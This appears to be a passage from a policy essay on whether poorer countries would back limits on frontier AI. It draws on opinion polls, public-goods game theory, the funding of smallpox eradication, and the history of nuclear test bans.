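Public First asked about a pause directly in a September 2026 poll for Politico. It surveyed more than 2,000 people each in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany. Respondents could say that AI is already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because of the benefits. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) ("People want to slow AI development"), between 45.1% and 50.8% in each country chose the pause and between 30.6% and 39.8% chose to continue. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

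Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* ("Panic over AI is spreading globally") adds that majorities in several of these countries would accept falling behind others in AI if that meant a safer approach. The timing may have raised the figures, since Public First ran the poll from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei published his call to pace the frontier.

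Support for a pause also depends on how the question is worded. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that 64% of Americans want an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe. That condition makes a pause sound as if it has almost no downside. Politico's question mentioned the benefits people would give up, and support was closer to half. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans also said AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), but people can think that without supporting a halt.

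All six countries in the Politico poll are rich. Polls on extreme risk have covered far fewer countries than polls on general attitudes. In August 2025, Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* database listed 161 questions in 37 countries about general feelings towards AI, but only 13 questions in 10 countries about extinction or catastrophic risk. *What does the public think about AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), draws mainly on North American and European surveys and warns against generalising from them.

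The same question might not measure the same thing in Ghana. A Ghanaian teacher whose pupils speak Dagbani might reasonably deny that AI is already good enough, because models handle Dagbani badly, and still have no view on whether companies should train larger models. Being willing to fall behind also means little in a country with no frontier developer.

The closest thing to a comparison of fears about AI is the Public First survey of June 2026. Loss of human control and misuse by bad actors were among the most common worries, and many respondents described AI taking control as a major source of anxiety. But these results combine all 15 countries, and people in the eight rich ones may account for most of the fear.

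### Trust in products and support for limits

High trust in AI does not show that people oppose frontier limits. In polling for *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), Morning Consult asked people whether they trusted particular AI brands "to do the right thing" and found high trust in Africa, South America and Asia. Airline passengers also trust the airline, but few would want governments to stop inspecting aircraft.

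People in developing countries can both trust AI and worry about it. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* reports that three-quarters of respondents in the Middle East and Africa trusted AI, compared with less than a third in North America and Western Europe. It also reports that nearly all respondents in India, Kenya and South Africa worried about how companies and governments handle their data. MyData's *Changes in International Public Attitudes to Digital Governance and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey by Carleton University, the think tank CIGI and Ipsos in which people across regions wanted clearer rules and stronger accountability.

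Pew also found that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI well, against a median of 55% across the countries surveyed. The Indian government might therefore have more public support for signing an agreement on frontier AI than governments whose citizens doubt their competence. However, in the Melbourne survey, people in emerging economies were more likely than those in rich countries to say that present safeguards are adequate. This suggests less demand for new ones, although few respondents probably knew what the present safeguards were.

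Optimism about AI is still some evidence against support for limits. People who expect AI to bring them jobs and better schools will think they would lose more from a delay (C in the earlier notation). A pause that slowed new products would probably get less support in Nigeria than in Britain, even if people in both countries agreed about the danger.

### Writers who want a part in the debate on extreme risk

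Some of the clearest arguments for taking extreme risk seriously in Africa come from *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), written by 25 researchers, most at African institutions. It calls the risks of frontier models "universal", although unequally distributed, which is close to the first premise of the shared-exposure reply. It concludes that Africans should help decide how the world manages those risks. At present few African governments are prepared for this. Only 26.8% of the African states it measured had done anything concrete on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and no African country had an AI safety institute.

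Segun and colleagues divide the risks of AI into immediate ones and remote, potentially catastrophic ones, but most of their examples are immediate. Ugandan police said that facial recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists feared that the government would use it against its opponents. Altered audio clips spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election and worsened ethnic tensions. Before Ghana's presidential election, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write political comments, and OpenAI banned its accounts. None of these abuses required a more capable model than those already on sale, so a cap on frontier training would not have prevented them.

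Their plan has five parts: a policy that puts the rights of the most vulnerable first, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety. These would help African governments judge frontier risks for themselves and bargain over limits, but the plan includes no limit on frontier AI. Segun and colleagues also stress sovereignty because of the continent's colonial history, and they describe the strategies of American and Chinese companies as something of a "digital land grab". They would probably object to limits that Washington and Beijing had agreed without them, as Kumari did in India.

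Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) make an economic argument for safety in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*. ("Global Majority" means the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.) They point out that trust in the security of the mobile payment service M-PESA was part of the reason Kenyans adopted it. A ransomware attack in 2022 hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost about 2.4% of the country's annual GDP. They also put the cost of cybercrime in Africa in 2021 at $4.12 billion, or 10% of GDP, but $4.12 billion is closer to 0.15% of the continent's GDP, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

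This is a good argument for secure software and competent regulators but a weaker one for frontier limits, because M-PESA succeeded without anyone slowing the development of mobile phones. Wiaterek and Adan also helped write the African agenda, as did Abungu, whose paper on highly capable AI makes a similar case. These works share authors, so they are not three independent signs of wide support.

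In Nigeria, organisers have begun teaching researchers and officials about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and catastrophic risk. One of them argues that weak institutions are a danger because people could gradually lose meaningful control over AI where no regulator is able to notice. On this view, a catastrophe could start outside the places where frontier AI is built.

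### Writers who put present harms first

Others think the debate should start with problems other than extreme risk. A senior attorney in Rwanda's Ministry of Justice, writing in The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, wants poorer countries to join the AI debate immediately but asks who is included when experts discuss "our" future. A credit system trained on Western habits might refuse a West African family a funeral loan because it classes the expense as irresponsible. During the genocide against the Tutsi, killers used the Kinyarwanda word *gukora*, "to work", to mean killing, so an AI system that translated testimony literally could mislead a court. The attorney wants countries to deal with such exclusion "even before we get to the question" of whether AI threatens humanity.

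*The Invisibility Hypothesis* raises a similar concern, that people without digital records will lose access to credit. Much of the African agenda reflects this kind of concern too, as its account of AI risks gives far more space to surveillance and lost work than to loss of control. The dispute over whether attention to catastrophe draws money and effort away from these problems is about fairness as well as risk.

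*How emerging economies are changing the AI race* (2026), a column in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, instead gives priority to using AI quickly. It calls the contest to build frontier models "a spectator sport" for nearly 190 countries and says their real task is to use AI in public services. Its main example is Bhashini, an Indian government platform that handles more than 300 million translations a month, so a pensioner in Odisha can file a complaint in Odia. The column counts high public trust as an advantage because trust gives governments more freedom to introduce new systems. The United Arab Emirates hopes to supply much of the region's AI infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

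The column appeared in January, months before the attack on Hugging Face, and does not discuss catastrophe. But its argument supports the view that most countries would lose fairly little from a cap on the largest training runs.

African governments have also given more weight to opportunity than to danger. According to Wiaterek and colleagues, the declaration from the 2025 AI summit in Kigali emphasised development more than systemic risk.

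People can rank a risk low and still think it is real. A health minister in Malawi may put malaria first because it kills children every week, and still believe that an engineered pandemic is possible. The Rwandan attorney cites warnings that AI could escape human control and doesn't dispute them. Polls of people's main worries can't distinguish low priority from disbelief. A better poll would measure how likely Kenyans think an AI catastrophe is, and whether they would wait an extra year for better models if that made one less likely. People who thought the risk real but less urgent than others might accept a limit with small drawbacks and refuse one with large drawbacks, while those who thought it imaginary would have no reason to wait.

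## Who should hold back, and who should pay, if safety is a global public good?

The third premise of the shared-exposure reply is that frontier limits that include a late-developing country reduce the harm. But the limits might work without Kenya or Bolivia taking part. Protection from an AI catastrophe is a global public good, because it reaches every country, nobody can withhold it from any of them, and one country can enjoy it without leaving less for the others. Economists have studied whose effort such goods depend on and who will be tempted to leave the work to others.

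### Whose effort counts

The simplest theory assumes that contributions add up. If three countries cut their carbon emissions by 5, 3 and 1 million tonnes, the atmosphere gets the benefit of a 9-million-tonne cut. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. If three villagers build sections of a sea wall 5, 3 and 1 metres high, the wall keeps out 1 metre of water. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. If three countries try to deflect an asteroid, one success is enough. For contributions x₁, x₂ and x₃, the supply X is

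- total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁, x₂ and x₃
- best shot: X = the largest of x₁, x₂ and x₃.

The rule affects how tempting it is to free-ride. A villager whose neighbours have built to 3 metres will be flooded if he stops at 2 and will waste bricks if he goes on to 4, so he will probably match them. A country that expects another to deflect the asteroid can save its money. Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with players who contributed in turn, and the results strongly supported the theory. The paper also noted that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts, though governments may be less generous than players in a laboratory.

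The economist Scott Barrett applied these ideas to countries in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, describes Barrett's main types of public good as a spectrum. It runs from goods that one country can supply, which Barrett calls "single best effort", to weakest-link goods, which need every country. Total-effort goods fall in between because they need many countries but can do without small ones. Monaco and Montenegro, for example, emit too little greenhouse gas to affect the climate much.

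Barrett also discusses mutual restraint, which countries supply by not doing something. The research group AI Impacts (2016) gives the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on nuclear testing as examples. One defector can spoil either a mutual-restraint good or a weakest-link good, but the incentive to defect differs. The last villager has the strongest reason to finish the sea wall when everyone else has finished, whereas the last country to keep a weapon may gain most from keeping it when everyone else has given it up.

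### Where AI safety fits

| Type of good | What decides the supply | Example | Part of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The most successful country | Deflecting an asteroid | Research on controlling AI |
| Mutual restraint | Every capable country holding back | No nuclear tests | A pause in frontier training |
| Weakest link | The least careful country | Eradicating a disease | Keeping dangerous models from spreading |
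| Total effort | The sum of all contributions | Cutting carbon emissions | Testing models and reporting incidents |

Research is mostly a single-best-effort good. If a laboratory in Toronto found a reliable way to tell whether a model was hiding its aims and published the method, a company in Lagos could use it without having paid for it. Nigeria's free-riding would do little harm, since its small research budget was unlikely to produce the discovery. The greater danger is that rich countries also wait for one another to fund the research. In September 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Venice and called AI safety a global public good. Gardels reproduces their recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists wanted states, philanthropists and companies to set up independent funds for safety and verification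 research, with an eventual target of a third of AI research and development, but they did not propose how countries should divide the cost.

A pause in frontier training requires mutual restraint, which only the countries and companies capable of that training can exercise. Kenya, for example, can't stop a training run that nobody there is carrying out. A company that continued while its rivals paused would gain a lead, so an agreement would need some way to check compliance. The temptation to continue is weaker if the company fears losing control of what it builds, because it would be endangering itself too.

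Keeping dangerous models from spreading is closer to a weakest-link good. If one developer publishes the weights of a model that can help design a virus, or a thief copies them from a badly protected server, careful developers elsewhere cannot undo the spread. But the weak link may be a company in a rich country. Most of the models that would be dangerous to copy are in the United States and China.

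Anomaly's criticism of Barrett's book raises a difficulty for this approach. Barrett treated international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods. Anomaly objected that few people had an informed opinion on these technologies, and that Barrett relied on a handful of pessimistic forecasts that innovation might overturn. People disagree about frontier AI in a similar way.

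Almost nobody wants an engineered pandemic, so protection from one is a public good on any view. But people disagree about whether a pause is a good way to get that protection.

### What smallpox eradication cost, and who paid

Smallpox is the best evidence that rich countries can have selfish reasons to pay poor ones for safety. In 1967, when the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against it, the disease killed perhaps 1.5 to 2 million people. The last natural outbreak ended in Somalia in 1977. Eradication is a weakest-link good, as Miller, Barrett and Henderson explain in *Control and Eradication*, because travellers can carry the virus abroad as long as it circulates anywhere. (Henderson had led the campaign, so he was not a neutral judge of its value.)

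Miller and colleagues put the yearly benefit of eradicating smallpox at $1,070 million for developing countries and $350 million for industrial ones. The campaign cost $298 million, of which countries where smallpox was still endemic paid about $200 million and international sources paid $98 million. The benefit was 159 times the total cost and 483 times the international part, if the savings continue forever and are discounted at 3% a year. The combined yearly benefit of $1,420 million is then worth 1,420 ÷ 0.03, or about $47,300 million.

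The figures for developing countries are rough, because *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the campaign's official history, extrapolates them from Indian data. About $1,000 million of the $1,070 million is the estimated lost output of people who died. Another study put India's yearly benefit at $150 million rather than $722 million. If the estimate for all developing countries were too high by the same factor, the campaign would still have returned about 64 times its cost.

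Rich countries gained from smallpox eradication mainly because they no longer had to protect themselves. The United States had already stopped smallpox from spreading at home, but keeping it out cost about $150 million in 1968. Most of this was the cost of vaccination and the working days lost to it, and nine people died of complications from the vaccine. The country could not safely stop vaccinating until the disease was gone from places with much weaker health services. Although it was the largest donor to eradication, its savings matched its total contribution every 26 days.

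Some endemic countries needed help because they lacked the means, and others because they had little reason to hurry. India began a smallpox programme in 1959 that failed, largely for administrative reasons. In Brazil and parts of eastern Africa, the common form of the virus caused mild illness and few deaths, so health ministries had more urgent problems. In a weakest-link case, a country that gains little from eradication can delay it for all the others, so those that gain most have a reason to pay. Even so, the endemic countries paid two-thirds of the cost.

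In 1966 the World Health Assembly approved a yearly budget of only $2.4 million for smallpox eradication, by the narrowest of margins. According to *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007), theory suggests that free-riding should not have threatened either eradication or its financing, yet the campaign almost failed. The United States alone could have paid the whole international bill and recovered the money in about eight months. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* blames free-riding among donors, and the official history also blames scepticism after a campaign against malaria had spent more than $2 billion and failed. Eradication needed every country's participation, but any rich country could have funded it, so each could hope that another would.

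Payments for AI safety would be harder to sustain than payments for smallpox eradication, because countries could stop vaccinating once smallpox had gone, whereas limits on frontier AI would need enforcing every year. Miller and colleagues call such continuing effort "control" rather than eradication, and note that paying for it has been a major problem in developing countries. Smallpox was also easier to check for because it caused a distinctive rash, whereas outsiders can't see a copied model on a private server. Independent commissions visited 63 countries to confirm that smallpox had gone.

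Money is not always enough to secure cooperation. In 2004 local leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano refused to take part in a polio vaccination drive, claiming that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and sterility drugs. The disease spread to nine countries that had been free of it, even though the worldwide effort had already cost more than $3 billion. A government that sees frontier limits as a foreign plot might likewise refuse a payment that would leave it better off.

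### A game with a leader and a latecomer

Suppose one country leads in AI and another is a latecomer with large data centres, where developers could train models that the leader's laws forbid. The leader can restrain itself by limiting its companies, and the latecomer by closing its data centres to such work. Using invented figures, suppose also that an AI catastrophe would cost the leader $100 billion and the latecomer $60 billion, and that restraint would cost the leader $5 billion and the latecomer $3 billion. The probability of a catastrophe is 10% if neither restrains itself, 4% if only the leader does, 9% if only the latecomer does, and 1% if both do.

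Each country's expected cost is the probability of a catastrophe times the country's loss from it, plus the cost of restraint if the country holds back. If both hold back, for example, the latecomer's expected cost is 0.01 × 60 + 3 = 3.6.

| | Latecomer restrains itself | Latecomer carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader restrains itself** | Leader 6, latecomer 3.6 | Leader 9, latecomer 2.4 |
| **Leader carries on** | Leader 9, latecomer 8.4 | Leader 10, latecomer 6 |

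The leader's expected cost is lower if it restrains itself, whether the latecomer does the same (6 against 9) or not (9 against 10). The leader's restraint also lowers the latecomer's expected cost from 6 to 2.4, at no cost to the latecomer. If the latecomer also restrained itself, the probability of catastrophe would fall by another three percentage points. That would save it 0.03 × 60 = 1.8 but cost it 3, so it free-rides.

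The second premise of the shared-exposure reply holds throughout this example. Full limits cut the probability of catastrophe by nine points, which is worth 5.4 to the latecomer, more than the 3 it loses by restraining itself. It would rather have both countries restrain themselves than neither, but it would most like the leader to do so alone. In the earlier notation, (p − q) × D is greater than C, but (r − q) × D is not. Exposure therefore gives a latecomer a strong reason to want the leaders limited and a weaker reason to limit itself.

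Greater exposure could lead the country to join unpaid, since joining would save it more than 3 if its loss exceeded 100. It would also join if restraint cost less than 1.8. Greater exposure would not persuade a country whose participation hardly affects the probability of catastrophe, such as one with no large data centres or AI developers.

In disease eradication, Miller and colleagues worry most about the case where the last country to act may have no reason to do so, even after every other country has acted, because it would get only a fraction of the world's gain. In *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett used a model combining epidemiology, economics and game theory to show that coordination is not always enough to achieve eradication, even when the world as a whole would gain from it. He concluded that eradication generally requires strong international institutions.

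The latecomer's choice also depends on whether the leader would slow down alone. Suppose restraint cost the leader 7 instead of 5. Acting alone, the leader would save only 6 by cutting the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 4%, so it would not slow down. If the latecomer had already committed, the leader would save 8 and would join. The latecomer could then expect a cost of 3.6 if it committed and 6 if it refused, so it would commit without payment. A leader that says it won't slow down alone may therefore get more cooperation than one that plainly will, provided the latecomer believes it and the latecomer's commitment would change the leader's decision.

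Rivalry between two leaders is harder to resolve. Suppose each would lose 100 in a catastrophe and 5 by pausing, and the probability of catastrophe is 10% if neither pauses, 8% if one does and 4% if both do. If both pause, each has an expected loss of 9, compared with 10 if neither does. But neither has a reason to pause, because carrying on gives a leader an expected loss of 8 rather than 9 if the other pauses, and 10 rather than 13 if the other doesn't. Latecomers can't affect the outcome in this example, although their safety depends on it.

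### Paying and punishing

In the original game, the leader would gain 3 if the latecomer joined, and the latecomer would lose 1.2. Any side payment (money, technology or access in return for joining) between 1.2 and 3 would leave both better off. With a payment of 2, for example, the leader's cost falls from 9 to 8 and the latecomer's from 2.4 to 1.6.

The leader could instead threaten a penalty worth more than 1.2, such as a tariff. The latecomer would still join, but its cost would rise to 3.6 while the leader kept the whole gain. The Venice scientists suggested making market access conditional on compliance with global standards, which would be a penalty of this kind. Poorer countries depend heavily on foreign markets, so for them the choice between payment and penalty could matter as much as the limits themselves. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used both payments and penalties,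 according to Times Higher Education's *Prisoners to me, me, me*.

Payments can create bad incentives. Under the Kyoto Protocol's carbon market, factories in China and India could sell credits for destroying a waste gas from refrigerant production, and some appear to have made extra refrigerant to earn more credits. If leaders paid only countries with data centres capable of frontier training, other countries would have a reason to build them. It would be safer to pay for things that are useful anyway, such as inspectors, secure computing for hospitals or guaranteed access to existing models.

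Game theory can show which payments would leave everyone better off, but not who ought to pay or whether the arrangement would be fair. In the example with two leaders, a joint pause would be worth 3.6 to a latecomer with a loss of 60, and a payment of slightly more than 1 to each leader could sustain it. So a few latecomers could profitably pay the United States and China to stop endangering them.

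### The Carnegie and Oxford paper

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to apply this theory to AI. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published it in March 2025, and many of its 16 authors work at Oxford or at Chinese institutions. The paper classes shared safety standards as total effort, basic monitoring in every country as weakest link, and breakthroughs such as new verification methods as best shot. It also warns of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with looser rules.

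The paper's list of three types leaves out mutual restraint, the type that best describes a frontier pause. The paper does describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which states are slow to spend on safety because they fear rivals will spend on offensive AI instead. But a pause doesn't fit well under any of the three types, so the paper is less useful on the measure that late-developing countries are most likely to hear about.

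Blomquist and colleagues also list several difficulties with treating AI safety as a public good. One is that if everyone is responsible for safety, the few companies and governments that create the danger may escape blame. Sorting the goods by type partly answers this worry, because a mutual-restraint good clearly depends on those able to do the dangerous thing.

Safety and capability are also hard to separate. Better tools for understanding a model's inner workings might help regulators check it and also help engineers make it more powerful, which would limit what leaders could safely offer as a side payment. Blomquist and colleagues think testing protocols, incident response and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capability. Leaders could probably share these with little risk, but a government that wanted stronger AI for its schools might not value them much as payment.

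Blomquist and colleagues also take the ladder-pulling objection seriously. Safety requirements could slow poorer countries' access to AI, much as those countries feared that limits on emissions would slow their industrialisation. Some people reply that safe AI will eventually make everyone rich. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that developing countries can accept this, because countries without a voice in the rules now might be shut out of the early benefits and later decisions. They recommend sharing knowledge and building these countries' ability to govern AI.

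Free-riding could affect companies as well as countries. A company pays the full cost of its safety research but gets only part of the benefit, and might do less if others expected to receive the results for free. States may also refuse to give an international body authority over them.

Blomquist and colleagues propose a research agenda rather than policies, and suggest that rules could develop from the national level upwards, as they did for nuclear, aviation and food safety, which would let governments use existing institutions. But aviation rules improved after crashes that killed hundreds of people, not billions. Gradual improvement is much less reassuring when the first serious failure could be irreversible, and Blomquist and colleagues themselves warn that adding safeguards after deployment would be far harder.

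### Could countries such as India make a difference?

In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) challenged the assumption that countries in the Global South can play only a marginal part in preventing an AI catastrophe. They named India, Singapore and Brazil among the countries that might matter. Singapore is rich, so India and Brazil are better tests of what late-developing countries could do. Three of the paper's four claims concern how companies build and use models, and the fourth concerns international rules.

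They argued that developers might train highly capable AI on supercomputers or rented servers in the Global South, which would make the host governments' decisions important. Malaysia's planned data centres and the American chip rule of November 2026, which targets Chinese companies' use of chips in third countries, both make this more plausible than it was in 2023. However, the hosts' influence is limited because Washington can restrict the chips their data centres depend on.

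Model adaptation also matters. Abungu and colleagues worried that people in these countries could fine-tune open models, meaning train them further for a particular purpose, until they became dangerous. Open-weight models are now much stronger, and fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards at a small fraction of the cost of building it. But this is no easier in São Paulo than in Paris. What usually matters most is the developer's decision to release the weights, and the leading open models come mostly from Chinese and American companies. India or Brazil would matter more if its own companies released models near the frontier.

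Abungu and colleagues also pointed to the workers in some of these countries who rate models' answers for a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their leverage looks weaker now. Developers still use human ratings, but they also train models on tasks that software can check. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned to reason largely by practising mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. If Kenyan raters refused to work on a model, they would probably delay it less than they could have in 2023.

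Abungu and colleagues also thought that the way developing countries talked about development had influenced international rules. In climate negotiations, many of these countries argued that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back their growth. In patent disputes, they argued that public health should come first. Abungu and colleagues asked what would happen if these countries decided that highly capable AI was crucial to their development.

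Many governments now lean that way. The BRICS leaders' declaration of September 2026 and the Kigali declaration of 2025 both gave more space to AI's opportunities than to its most serious risks. If governments ever negotiate a global cap, a large group of countries could use this story to weaken it or to demand payment for accepting it. Its influence is still untested, because the main talks on frontier AI are between the United States and China. The story also conflates using AI more widely with building more powerful models. The World Bank's evidence suggests that many poorer countries could gain a great deal from wider use without anyone building a much more powerful model. A government that made this distinction could defend its development plans and still support a cap on the largest training runs.

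### Countries that are nobody's weakest link

The obvious objection is that this argument applies to perhaps a dozen countries. Malaysia and India have data centres and engineers, but Chad and Malawi could ignore every frontier limit without making anyone less safe. A badly governed country with no advanced chips is less dangerous than a well-governed one with a careless AI company. Abungu and colleagues quote Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman's claim that AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology", which is therefore too strong if taken literally.

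On training frontier models, the objection is largely right. A one-gigawatt data centre would need more electricity than all of Malawi's power stations can produce. Malawi can therefore stay outside a cap without weakening it, and the leading AI countries have no selfish reason to pay it to join. The third premise then holds only in a weaker form, since limits would make Malawians safer but Malawi's signature would add almost nothing.

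A country's importance can change, though, especially once limits take effect elsewhere. AI Impacts lists ships changing flag among its examples of weakest-link problems. Shipowners can register vessels in countries with lower taxes or looser rules, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, none of them a traditional shipping power, now register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage. A data centre is much harder to move than a registration, because it needs chips, cables and a lot of electricity. Still, a small country with spare hydropower and a government short of money could become attractive to developers within a few years. It would be cheaper to agree on rules with such a country before it had investors and jobs to protect.

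Misusing a model takes far less equipment than training one. Someone planning an attack could download an open model in a city with no AI industry, and no government can watch every laptop. Companies abroad control most of the safeguards, so asking poor countries to police downloads would burden them heavily and probably achieve little.

If an engineered virus first spread in Malawi, how quickly local clinics detected it would affect Norway too. Countries with good hospitals and large vaccine budgets would therefore have a selfish reason to pay for laboratories and disease surveillance in Malawi, as they did for smallpox vaccinators. Unlike a promise not to train frontier models, the laboratories would also help Malawi with the cholera and measles it already has.

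## Have poorer countries backed limits on dangerous technologies before?

No government in Malawi or Chad has had to vote on a cap on frontier AI, but poorer countries have voted on limits to other technologies that endanger people across borders. Four examples are the disputes over nuclear testing, nuclear weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases. India had a stake in all four, and its position varied with what it stood to lose.

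### Nuclear testing, 1954 to 1963

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had predicted. Radioactive dust fell on 236 Marshall Islanders on nearby atolls and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of the crew died that September.

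On 2 April Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a "standstill" on test explosions. According to the House of the People's *Parliamentary Debates* (1954), the official record of the lower house, he said that the bomb affected people everywhere, "whether we are involved in wars or power blocs or not", and that even scientists did not know how far its effects would reach or how long they would last. He wanted the nuclear powers to publish what they knew, including effects that were only probable, and urged countries that did not make the weapons to speak up against a destructive potential "which menaces all alike".

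Nehru, the leader of a very poor country, stated the first premise of the shared-exposure reply, that the danger is shared. He added that Asians always seemed to be nearest the nuclear tests, so he thought the danger was also unequal.

On 10 May, less than six weeks later, Nehru made a version of the ladder-pulling objection in *Atomic energy can be used for peaceful purposes*, a speech to the same house. He argued that nuclear power mattered far more to India, which was short of energy, than to the United States, which had plenty, and that rich countries might therefore gain by restricting it. He described an American proposal for an international agency that would own uranium mines and nuclear plants everywhere, post its own guards at them and decide which countries could build more. He said India would limit its independence "in common with other countries" if the limits served the common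 good and were "not dominated over by certain countries, however good their motives".

The two speeches are consistent. Nehru wanted to stop tests that India did not carry out and to keep open a source of energy it hoped to use. A cynic could say he supported only limits that did not require India to give anything up.

The superpowers largely ignored the standstill proposal, according to The Wire's *Homi Bhabha, Jawaharlal Nehru and the Bomb*, although the Eisenhower administration briefly considered halting US tests. In April 1955, 29 Asian and African governments, including China's, met at Bandung in Indonesia and asked the nuclear powers to suspend testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. By then scientists had found radioactive strontium from fallout in children's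 teeth, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers, so it is hard to tell how much pressure from poorer countries contributed to the treaty.

More than 100 countries signed the treaty within months, and India was among the first. China, which was a year away from its first bomb, refused and condemned the treaty as an attempt to preserve a nuclear monopoly. China had supported the appeal at Bandung, when it had no weapon to test, but it later tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

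Countries joined the treaty without being paid. The three leading nuclear powers gave up their cheapest way of testing and moved underground, where the United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their tests. The treaty therefore protected other countries from fallout without reducing the leaders' advantage. A rule that made AI companies contain their riskiest experiments might work similarly.

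Limits on AI training would be harder to enforce than a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, though. Governments could detect a test from thousands of kilometres away and measure its fallout in milk. Outsiders can detect much less of a training run, and the catastrophe people fear from AI has not happened.

### India's refusal in 1996

India set off one nuclear device underground in 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. In 1996 negotiators in Geneva were finishing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear test explosions, but this time India opposed a ban.

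On 20 June India's negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, said that the draft seemed "shaped more by the technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States" than by the aim of disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996). The five recognised nuclear powers had by then carried out more than 2,000 tests. They could use the results to maintain and improve their weapons with computer simulations, which the treaty allowed. Iran's delegate also complained about simulations. India wanted the treaty to include a commitment to eliminate all nuclear weapons by a fixed date, but the nuclear powers would not agree.

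Ghose gave another reason in the same speech: India's neighbours were continuing their weapons programmes, and India could not accept restraints on its own capability while others kept theirs. Foreign minister Gujral (1996) told parliament in *Statement Re: Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* that the nuclear powers wanted to retain their "nuclear hegemony". He also objected to a clause that made the treaty's entry into force depend on India. Negotiators had added the clause on 28 June, two days after India withdrew its stations from the treaty's monitoring network.

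The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it only wanted to keep the option of having nuclear weapons, according to RFE/RL (1996), a broadcaster funded by the US government. He was at least partly right, since India exploded five more nuclear devices in May 1998. But a country that wants a bomb can still have a fair complaint about the terms on which others ask it to do without one. *India and the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a journal article, concludes that India's position was both principled and strategic.

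India could block the text in Geneva, where decisions needed consensus, but not in the UN General Assembly, which adopted the treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. Only Bhutan and Libya voted with India. Most poorer countries accepted the terms that India called discriminatory, though some had reservations. Bangladesh's delegate had said in June that the ban's value would depend on whether it led to disarmament. Mexico's delegate had warned that requiring ratification by particular countries would give their interests more weight than others'.

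Of the nuclear agreements, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty most resembles an AI cap that lets the leaders keep their models. Both apply one rule to everyone, and both let the leaders keep what they learned before the rule began. This suggests that most late-developing countries might accept such a cap, because they could not reach it anyway, while the few that could would object. Those few can block an agreement if it requires their consent. The test ban cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and India, one of the 44, has not signed. The United States signed but never ratified, so latecomers are not the only obstacle.

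### The campaign to ban nuclear weapons

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five that had them promised to pursue disarmament. By 2010 many governments believed the five had not kept their promise.

In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference on what nuclear explosions do to people. The first, in Oslo, drew 127 countries and concluded that no government or international body could cope with the immediate aftermath of even one detonation. Later discussions covered the effects on countries far from any war, including the famine that smoke from burning cities might cause. Campaigners argued that if a war between nuclear powers could starve people in Nigeria, Nigeria was entitled to a say in whether anyone should have the weapons.

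The shared-exposure reply is usually addressed to latecomers, but in this case the countries without the technology cited the shared danger in demanding that the leaders give it up.

In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans developing, testing, possessing or using such weapons. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. Most of the 122 were low- and middle-income countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa. South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, and Abungu and colleagues think this experience made it an influential voice for disarmament.

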